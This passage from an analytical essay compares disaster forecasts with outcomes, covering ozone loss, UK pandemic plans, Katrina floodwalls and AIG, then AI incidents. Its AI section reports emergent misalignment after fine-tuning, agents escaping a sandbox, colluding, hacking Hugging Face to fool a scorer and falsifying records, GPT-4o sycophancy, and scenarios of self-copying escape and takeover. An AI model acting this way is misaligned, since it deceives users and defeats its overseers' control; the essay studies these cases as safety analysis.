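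| Ozone loss elsewhere, 2060 | Small | Large, over the whole globe |

The UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns skin, has typically exceeded 9 in the populated south in recent summers, which is already very high. In the world avoided, it would average 25 within a few decades.

The simulation probably overstates what the 1987 agreement achieved by itself. It assumes that governments would have left CFCs unrestricted for seventy years while the ozone layer disappeared, and a later treaty seems much more likely. But a delay would still have been very harmful, because the gases last so long in the atmosphere.

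### Where the recovery stands

The ozone hole kept deepening for years after the treaty. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* lists the season's lowest satellite reading as 124 Dobson units in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Anyone judging the treaty by its results in 1994 would have called it a failure.

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

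The ozone hole can still be large in a given year. The 2026 hole covered an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who co-wrote the 2014 review with Douglass, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

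The remedy also has a gap. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the treaty exempts those that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty's drafters assumed only about 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could set recovery back by up to a decade. Governments can deal with the feedstocks by extending the existing remedy, but debris is a separate source that cutting CFCs does not address.

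### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

British officials expected a pandemic too, but many of their precautions were designed for influenza. In its 2017 National Risk Register, the government estimated that an influenza pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK. It assessed other new infectious diseases separately and expected an outbreak to kill perhaps 100. Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus, killed more than 200,000, a toll within the range the government had given for influenza.

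In July 2024, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The main plan was a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza, which ministers and officials largely abandoned once the pandemic began. The strategy was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. It therefore set out how to treat the sick, keep services running and cope with the deaths, but gave little attention to preventing infections.

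| Preparation for influenza | Use against Covid-19 |
|---|---|
| Stockpile of antiviral drugs | None |
| Advance contracts for influenza vaccine | None |
| Stockpile of masks, gloves and aprons | Useful, but too small and without gowns |
| Draft emergency legislation | Became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Research protocols that hospitals could start at once | In use from early 2020 |
| Mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine | Hardly any preparation |

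The drugs and vaccine contracts were useless because they worked only against influenza. Gloves protect nurses from almost any pathogen they might touch, and a research protocol that doesn't name a disease can start with any patient. The failure in the last row, testing and quarantine, did the most harm. These measures reduce contact between infected and healthy people, so they can slow nearly any infection that passes from person to person. They are the closest thing to remedies at the source in this case, though they don't quite qualify.

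Planning for influenza partly explains why officials neglected contact tracing. Someone with influenza often infects others within two or three days, before tracers can act. Covid-19 usually takes longer to pass on, so tracers have a better chance of stopping it, although people also spread it without symptoms. A planner preparing for influenza could reasonably have given tracing low priority.

Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus, which weakens that excuse. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease also caused by a coronavirus. The participants asked for work on quarantine and on expanding testing capacity. The Inquiry found that officials did too little with such lessons. To that extent, the case is one of ignored warnings.

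The 2011 strategy focused on influenza but stated that its plans could be adapted to other infections, such as SARS. Some could, as the table shows, but the strategy included no plan for mass testing that could be adapted or scaled up. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, blamed the approach more than the choice of virus. He told the Inquiry in 2023 that officials had planned for the consequences of a disaster instead of for stopping it. If he is right, the plan would also have failed against a sufficiently deadly influenza.

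The Inquiry accepted that it was reasonable to prioritise influenza, but not to the near-exclusion of everything else. The government replied in January 2025 that it was moving to plans organised by how a disease spreads, for instance through the air, by touch or through insects. This seems a sensible level of detail, because diseases that spread in the same way call for many of the same precautions. The government ran a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025.

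### The floodwalls of New Orleans

In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana spent a week planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees (earth banks that keep out floods) and left parts of New Orleans under as much as 20 feet of water. The planners expected more than 60,000 deaths. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city and killed more than a thousand people in the region.

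The planners correctly foresaw the source, the kind of harm and the place, but only part of the mechanism. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed the flood defences, set up a task force to investigate them. The task force counted about 50 major breaches and attributed all but four to overtopping, in which water pours over a levee or wall and washes away the soil behind it. The planners had imagined something close to this, but in their scenario the levees held.

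The other four breaches began in the foundations, before the water reached the top. Three were in the walls of the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, which drain the city into Lake Pontchartrain. These walls failed before the water rose to the level they were supposed to withstand. They were concrete panels on steel sheets driven into an earth bank. As the water rose in the 17th Street canal, the wall leaned outwards and a gap opened between the steel and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pushed against the full depth of the wall, and a layer of soft clay underneath gave way. At London Avenue, the wall stood on sand, and water seeping through the sand weakened the ground.

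The Corps was investigating its own work, but a separate team led by the University of California, Berkeley, also found that the canal walls had failed before the water overtopped them. The teams disagreed about details, including which soil layer had slipped at 17th Street.

The missed mechanism mattered for some precautions but not for others:

| Precaution | Against overtopping | Against foundation failure |
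|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the city | Works | Works |
| Build the canal walls higher | Works | Fails, and may add to the load |
| Drive the steel deeper | Does little | Works |
| Close the canals to the lake with gates | Works in the canals | Works in the canals |

Evacuation saved the most lives. About a million people left before the storm, many of them on motorways where officials had turned all the lanes outbound. Leaving protected them regardless of how the water would get in. But evacuation did nothing for houses, and tens of thousands of people who had no car or chose to stay were still in the city. The Pam planners had expected many people to be unable to leave, but had not finished the plans for moving them, for reasons unrelated to the soil.

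The mechanism was crucial for the engineers. In 2007, a review panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers estimated that nearly two-thirds of the deaths would not have occurred if the levees and walls had held and the pumps had kept working. An official who raised the canal walls because of the Pam scenario would have spent money on the wrong part of them.

The mechanism was also partly on record, as with the clouds over Antarctica, but the people who needed the evidence had not understood it. In 1985 the Corps built a similar test wall in a Louisiana swamp and raised the water against it until it leaned. The engineer David Rogers and colleagues argued in 2015 that the Corps had misread this test and then used shorter steel sheets in the canals to save money.

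Gates were the best available precaution against storm surge in the canals. A gate keeps the surge away from the walls, so nobody has to predict how a wall might fail. The Corps had considered gates before it built the higher walls, but local agencies worried that closed gates would interfere with pumping rainwater out of the city. The Corps added temporary gates within a year of the flood and has since replaced them with permanent ones.

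### Whether earlier margin calls would have saved AIG

Those who warned about derivatives in the 1990s mostly wanted closer regulation. They might have obtained a rule requiring central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract, guarantees payment to both, and collects a deposit called margin from each. AIG's contracts gave the banks collateral only after the insured debt had lost value, whereas margin also covers possible later losses.

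Balson and Rausser (2016), in *Pretrade and risk-based clearing*, calculated what a clearing house would have demanded from AIG. They used market indexes of securities backed by subprime mortgages to estimate how far the insured debt had fallen, and then added an allowance for a bad month:

Margin = loss so far + 2.33 × √22 × daily standard deviation × price

The standard deviation measures how much the price usually moves in a day. Multiplying it by the square root of 22, the number of trading days in a month, gives a monthly figure. Multiplying that by 2.33 gives the allowance, a fall that should be exceeded in only 1% of months if price changes follow a normal distribution. If a security trades near its full value and moves by 0.5% on a typical day, the allowance is about 5.5% of that value. On $63 billion of securities, roughly the size of AIG's subprime exposure, that would be about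 $3.4 billion.

By one calculation, AIG would have faced a demand for about $7.7 billion by late February 2007, less than $3 billion of it for losses that had already occurred. Its first actual demand, from Goldman Sachs that July, was for $1.8 billion. By September the indexes implied losses of more than $11 billion and margin of more than $20 billion. The banks' demands lagged the implied losses until September 2008, at one point by more than $20 billion.

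On these figures, the collateral calls came too late, when AIG could no longer raise the money. This reverses the usual complaint that the calls destroyed the company. AIG could have paid a large demand in early 2007, when it was still strong and hedging was still cheap. A clearing house would also have set the price of the securities, so AIG could not have spent months disputing it with Goldman.

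Balson and Rausser had proposed this kind of clearing before, and Balson was the director of a company called OTC Online (OTC means over-the-counter, or privately negotiated), so they had a stake in the answer. Their calculation also relied on indexes that covered only about half of the portfolio by value, which they extended to older securities by using AIG's own valuations. They did not model how AIG would have reacted. They think an $8 billion demand would have gotten the board's attention and led it to hedge. That is plausible, but AIG's managers had been worried enough to stop insuring subprime debt a year earlier, and they still kept the contracts they already had. Even if AIG had hedged, another company would have taken on the losses.

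Clearing can also worsen the cash shortage it is meant to prevent. The allowance for a bad month grows when prices become more volatile. For mortgage securities, even those rated AAA, it exceeded 30% of face value at the height of the crisis, so the clearing house would have asked for the most cash when cash was hardest to find. Many of AIG's contracts also had unusual terms that made them harder to clear, although Balson and Rausser argue that an approximate margin is still possible.

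A margin rule would probably have worked, at least in part, against what happened with AIG's swaps. A regulator who feared only defaults would have had good reason to require margin, and the same deposits would have covered a fall in price. But margin on derivatives would not have affected AIG's securities lending. A limit on the whole company's mortgage risk would have worked against both problems, but the people who issued the general warnings about derivatives did not ask for one.

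### Choosing between a remedy at the source and a barrier

If somebody has to choose before the disaster, the answer depends on how much of the risk comes through the mechanism they expect. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.1 and would cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. A remedy at the source costs 5 and stops 80% of the risk from every mechanism. A barrier costs 2 and stops 95% of the risk from the expected mechanism, but none of the rest. With q for the share of the risk that comes through the expected mechanism, the total expected costs are:

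Remedy at the source: 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7

Barrier: 2 + 10 × (1 − 0.95q) = 12 − 9.5q

The two are equal when q = 5/9.5, or about 53%. Above that, the barrier is better.

| Share of risk from the expected mechanism | Cost with the barrier | Cost with the remedy at the source |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.45 | 7 |
| 60% | 6.30 | 7 |
| 50% | 7.25 | 7 |
| 30% | 9.15 | 7 |
| 10% | 11.05 | 7 |

In the last row the barrier is worse than doing nothing, which costs 10. At these prices it is never worth buying both.

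Allowing for unlisted mechanisms can change the decision. Suppose a planner divides the whole risk among three known mechanisms and gives the expected one 60%, which makes the barrier look better than the remedy at the source. A colleague points out that 20% of the risk probably comes from mechanisms nobody has listed. If the planner scales down the known shares accordingly, the expected mechanism falls to 48% and the remedy at the source becomes the better choice, even though nobody has identified a new mechanism. People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario, so most first estimates of q are probably too high.

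The larger the loss, the larger the expected mechanism's share, q, must be for the barrier to be the better choice. If the disaster would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the remedy at the source costs 25 in total and the barrier costs 102 − 95q, so the barrier is better only when q is above 81%. However large the loss, this threshold never exceeds about 84% (0.80 divided by 0.95).

The cost of choosing wrongly also depends on the size of the loss. When the loss is 100, buying the barrier in the belief that q is 90% costs an extra 2.15 if q is really 30%. Buying the remedy when q is really 90% costs an extra 3.55, so the cautious mistake is more expensive. When the loss is 1,000, wrongly buying the barrier costs an extra 48.5, while wrongly buying the remedy costs only 8.5.

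At that size, it is also usually worth paying for both measures. If the barrier stops 95% of what the remedy lets through by the expected mechanism, the two together cost 27 − 19q. This is less than the remedy alone when q is above about 11%, and less than the barrier alone unless q is almost 99% or higher.

The example ignores how long a remedy takes to work. A barrier may work as soon as it is built, but chlorine over Antarctica took more than a decade to start falling after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The example also treats the 80% as known. A remedy that omits part of the source, as the Protocol omitted feedstocks, prevents less than its designers expect.

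### Resilience and anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people could usually identify the right precaution in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them). He thought societies relied too much on anticipation.

Wildavsky argued that people can imagine many dangers, most of which will never happen, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Money spent guarding against all of them is no longer available for the danger that does arrive. Precautions also carry risks, and requiring proof that an action is safe before anyone may take it prevents people from learning by trial and error. He preferred general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which people can adapt to whatever emergency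 occurs. He still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

With partial foresight, the forecaster can predict the source but not the mechanism. On Wildavsky's view, this would count against a barrier, but less clearly against a remedy at the source, which requires less knowledge. Several of the cases support him. Spare cash at AIG would have helped with both the collateral calls and the securities borrowers. British hospitals could have used extra beds and staff in any pandemic, whereas the stockpiled antiviral drugs went unused.

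Resilience fails when nobody survives the first failure, because trial and error requires survivors with enough resources to act on what they learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in 2002 about disasters that could end humanity, writing that our approach to them "cannot be one of trial-and-error". A less extreme version applies to AIG, where whether the failure was survivable depends on whether we consider the company or the whole financial system. The system recovered and changed its rules, but AIG would not have had a second attempt without the government's money.

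Delay causes a similar problem even if the first failure is mild. When British researchers found the ozone hole, the CFCs that would deepen it for the next decade were already in the air or in people's refrigerators. The late response was tolerable partly because the damage appeared first over an almost uninhabited continent. If the stratospheric clouds that enable this ozone loss had formed over Europe, the same delay would have been far more dangerous.

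A defender of Wildavsky could reply that anticipation doesn't work against an unknown mechanism either, and that many great disasters begin with smaller ones from which people can learn. That is a good reason to look for early signs of harm, but people can learn from small failures only if these come first and somebody notices them. Douglass and colleagues point out that people had considered Antarctica's long series of ozone measurements unimportant until the measurements revealed the hole. In November 2026, governments discussed adding stations, particularly in the global South, to monitor the gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. They agreed that the gaps in the network mattered, but could not settle the operating arrangements for countries that might host the stations, and adopted no decision.

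## How early AI incidents compare with earlier forecasts

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare forecasts of one with the actual event. Smaller incidents can test forecasts of how AI systems behave, but not of how much damage they will do. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to judge how accurately earlier warnings predicted the source, kind of harm and mechanism.

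### Harmful answers from models trained on bad code

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, then train them to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with access to a finished model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without disclosing them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published a version of the work.

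*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone.

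Later experiments complicate that explanation, because other training data also produced misaligned answers.

| Subject of the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sports | 27.3% |
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Harmless aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Harmless scatological preferences | 4.5% |

The first three rates come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) and the last two from *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field. The two papers used different questions, and *Position* counted only coherent answers, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But *Position* notes that its rates are close to the 4% that another group reported for models trained on misaligned code. Some of the effect may therefore have little to do with bad intentions in the data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes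 a model's existing safety training.

Erosion alone probably does not explain the much higher rates in the first three rows. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also examined ten pairs of answers that the medical model had written. Each pair had one misaligned answer and one acceptable answer. In nine of the ten pairs, fine-tuning on finance or sports made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the acceptable one, just as fine-tuning on medicine had. This suggests that training on different subjects changes a model in a similar way, although ten pairs is a small test.

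Few researchers seem to have expected this. Turner and colleagues, who later reproduced the effect, wrote in 2025 that a survey of experts before publication had shown the result to be highly unexpected. The closest earlier warning was a 2023 paper in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models, even on harmless data, made them more likely to obey harmful requests.

The warning from Qi and colleagues was right about the source of the harm and partly right about the kind, because Betley's models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Researchers don't yet agree on the cause, so we can't yet judge whether the warning was right about the mechanism. It was close if fine-tuning mostly wears away earlier safety training, but it missed the mechanism if harmful examples teach a model a generally malicious way of answering.

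A company that had read the 2023 paper might have tested whether its fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests. Betley's models usually refused them, so they could have passed that test and still given dangerous advice to someone who had asked for nothing harmful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents inside a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents downloaded private code. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their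 attempts to solve the test.

Early accounts gave a simple motive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* said in July that the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and Küsters's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* said the model wanted to steal them.

Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reached a different conclusion in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had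 obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain what the agents did. The earlier causes of the misbehaviour are also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

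#### What earlier warnings had described

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is the best-known early warning about this kind of behaviour. One problem it describes is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting the way people measure success. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot when it sees no mess, "it might disable its vision so that it won't find any messes".

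A more recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's training makes its model "a good hacker". In a few rigged demonstrations, the model hides evidence of failure "in order to get better ratings". Later, the safety team finds that a stronger model might be able to hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped and "wanted" to survive.

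| Component | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Event, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A system trained to earn a reward | An AI company's most advanced model | OpenAI's models, including its most advanced |
| Kind of harm | Accidents in general | Hacking and dishonesty | A break-in at another company |
| Mechanism | The system interferes with how people measure its success | The model hides failures for better ratings, or escapes in order to survive | Agents work together to learn how to fool the scoring |

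Both forecasts were right about the source. *AI 2027* did better on the kind of harm because it mentioned hacking, while the 2016 paper covered almost any accident. Both were partly right about the mechanism. The 2016 paper identified the basic problem, a gap between the score and what the designers want, but its robot acts alone and interferes with its own sensors. *AI 2027* described hacking and dishonesty in separate passages, and its reason for an escape was survival, which does not seem to have been the agents' goal.

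#### Whether anyone foresaw it

Several people said afterwards that the incident fitted what they had expected. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face described it as a scenario the industry had been anticipating. Kai Chen, who runs alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of "challenges we've been tracking for a very long time" in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Küsters called it a textbook example of reward hacking.

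The word "textbook" is somewhat suspect, because Küsters applied it to a version of events in which the agents were looking for the answers. The term "reward hacking" fits the corrected version equally well, which suggests that it is too broad to distinguish the two mechanisms. Hindsight may also have made the match look closer than it was.

Ajeya Cotra's account is better evidence about the details, because she studies such risks and helped to investigate the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had not expected before she began investigating: so many agents, so much communication between them, their interest in the scoring, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, and their efforts to falsify records of what they had done. She wrote this list from memory, but hindsight usually makes people remember being less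 surprised than they were.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote, in a comment quoted by Platformer, that readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" if someone had published them as fiction. The people would have seemed too blind, and the AIs would have done strange things that nobody had trained them to do. People who had warned about AI for years would apparently have found an accurate forecast of this incident hard to believe.

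Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to blaming the AI at all. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), he says that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack. His point about instructions is weaker, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. An assessor who accepts Cools's view would attribute the incident to OpenAI's decisions, and would have to compare it with forecasts about careless testing instead of forecasts about AI.

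The error about the motive mattered less for prevention than one might expect. Keeping the answers off Hugging Face's servers would have done little, because the agents could already produce them. A truly isolated sandbox would have worked whatever the agents wanted. Metz and Stone report that an internal team at OpenAI had noticed models reaching the internet by late May, and OpenAI admits that such signals could have led it to respond earlier. To that extent, the company failed to act on what it knew, as British officials did after rehearsing for a coronavirus.

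### Flattery in GPT-4o

People had long feared that AI would manipulate public opinion. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo expected AI-generated propaganda to increase. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post for its accuracy but counts this among its few failed predictions. According to the blog Second Thoughts, one of AI 2027's authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

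On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

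OpenAI does not seem to have intended GPT-4o to be sycophantic. The company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training that rewards approval also rewards agreement, even when it is bad for the user.

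*AI 2027* had appeared about three weeks earlier, and its fictional model "is often sycophantic", telling researchers what they want to hear.

| Component | Kokotajlo, 2021 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Result for 2021 | Result for *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | AI that writes propaganda | A company's own assistant | Partly right | Right |
| Kind of harm | Manipulated public opinion | Pleasing falsehoods | Partly right | Right |
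| Mechanism | Somebody uses AI to persuade people | Training rewards good ratings | Wrong | Right |

The high grades in the last column are less impressive than they look because this was an easy forecast. Researchers had been documenting sycophancy in language models since 2022, so the scenario described a known fault that had not yet caused public embarrassment. It also placed the behaviour in late 2025 and directed it at researchers rather than the public. The 2021 forecast was much harder to make, and a fair comparison would account for that.

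The precautions against the two dangers hardly overlap. A company worried about propaganda might ban accounts that mass-produce political messages, but that would not have stopped an assistant from praising its users. Testing each update for sycophancy would have been much more useful. OpenAI did not use such a test when deciding on releases, although some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

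The quick withdrawal also supports Wildavsky's case for resilience. OpenAI did not prevent the fault, but it could restore an earlier version of the model within days. It had no comparable way to undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The attempt to grade *AI 2027*

Forecasters rarely grade their own scenarios in public, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does so for the first year of *AI 2027*. Its main measure is a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. A capability forecast to take six months that took eight would score 0.75.

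| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's, but this figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the scenario's original graph, but the graph misrepresented the underlying model, and growth was 1.04 times the pace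 in that model.

In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among their worst misses, so the higher estimate alone does not show that progress had sped up. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026 had held up well but called the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss". For example, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

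We can learn almost nothing about mechanism from a measure of pace. Suppose two forecasters predict the same revenue and test scores for 2026, but one expects trouble from propaganda and the other from agents that cheat on tests. Both would get the same multiplier whatever went wrong. In the scenario, a model that might survive on its own after an escape appears only in January 2027. Agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox six months before that date, although by the scenario forecasters' own measure, progress was slower than they had predicted. The two events differ in important ways, but the comparison shows that the pace of progress can be a poor guide to when a particular kind of trouble will arrive.

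The graders also assessed some of the scenario's qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. They assessed its predictions about model misbehavior less thoroughly. In the passage about sycophancy and hidden failures, they commented only on the claim that by late 2025 AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They named a possible counterexample, a July 2025 episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but could not decide whether it counted because users had partly provoked it.

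A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that the claim that a model is aligned, unlike a benchmark score, can't be graded until something goes wrong. This is true of general claims about alignment, but *AI 2027* could have included specific forecasts that can be checked, such as that a model will conceal failures in more than 1% of its tasks.

The scenario deserves credit for being specific. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, as the conjunction rule implies, but says working through events in detail is valuable even when a particular version is unlikely.

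### The limits of three chosen cases

All three cases were chosen because people already discussed them as examples of something feared. Like the well-known warnings about CFCs and derivatives, they are therefore not evidence of how often such fears come true. Some do not, as with the failed forecast about propaganda. The comparison also omits incidents that resembled no earlier warning, since nobody would think to compare them with one.

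Even a fairly selected set of three incidents would prove little. At least one earlier document was right about the source of each incident, but forecasters with an even chance of being right each time would get all three right one time in eight. The incidents are also not fully independent. GPT-4o learned to flatter because its training rewarded approval, and the agents at OpenAI attacked a company because they were trying to earn a score. Both could count as successes for the same idea, the 2016 warning about reward hacking.

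The cases are better evidence of how forecasts can go wrong than of how often they succeed. Cotra's list alone shows that a specialist can expect reward hacking and still be wrong about much of how it happens. The Hugging Face case also shows that the first account of a mechanism may be wrong, so anyone grading the forecasts in July 2026 would have compared them with something that did not happen.

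None of the incidents shows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require harmful behaviour that continued after people noticed it, or escaped notice altogether, and did irreversible damage. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Hugging Face survived the break-in. The claim that later systems will be harder to stop needs separate evidence.

To measure how good the forecasts are, an assessor could draw incidents at random from a public database and ask people who have not read the forecasts to describe each incident. Other people could then compare these descriptions with warnings from before the incidents. Grading forecasts that are still open would be simpler. At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. That forecast includes a source,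 a kind of harm and part of a mechanism, and its deadline is the end of February 2027.

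## Writing AI threat models that allow for an unexpected mechanism

A threat model describes how a system could cause harm, so that people can decide what to test for and guard against. Its writers will probably get some mechanisms wrong and miss others. Some people who warn about AI think this hardly matters, because they consider the outcome easier to predict than the path to it. Their critics reply that nobody can test for or guard against a danger unless someone states its mechanism.

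### The case for predicting only the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, though they don't claim to know how. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares predicting a superintelligence to predicting the chess program Stockfish 17. A human opponent can't predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but can easily predict that it will win.

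Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Somebody builds an AI system that is far better than people at steering events.
2. The system pursues an aim that conflicts with human survival.
3. A system that much better at steering events will reach its aim even if people resist.
4. People therefore lose, although nobody can say in advance how it will happen.

The chess analogy supports only the third step. Stockfish's aim conflicts with its opponent's because of the rules of chess, but an AI system's aim depends on its training, so the second step needs separate evidence.

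Quirk praises another of the book's examples, a lottery ticket, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will almost certainly lose, because we can count the winning tickets. We can predict that Stockfish will win because it has played many games against people. We have neither kind of evidence for an AI system that could defeat humanity.

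The starting position also matters. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes how strong players give weak ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. With enough pieces missing, the stronger player is no longer sure to win. An AI system that turned against people would also start at a disadvantage, since people control the power stations and data centers it would depend on.

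In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from AI above 90%. In a comment, titotal objected that Soares assumed an early AI system would win without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed out that only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional at the board game Go and the last time a professional beat the best AI.

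Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof, which seems about right. It shows that a machine can overtake people quickly once it is close to their level. But in Go both players have the same kind of stones and neither can switch the other off, so we can learn little from the game about how large a material disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

### The case for requiring a mechanism

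The opposing argument can also be set out in steps:

1. A tester has to know what to look for.
2. An engineer has to know the mechanism to choose a barrier.
3. A forecast that names no mechanism gives critics few intermediate claims to check, so they can hardly show that it is wrong before the disaster.
4. People should therefore spend little on a danger until somebody says how it would cause harm.

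*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in Reason magazine, criticizes it for the third problem in particular. The review calls the argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments" when an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

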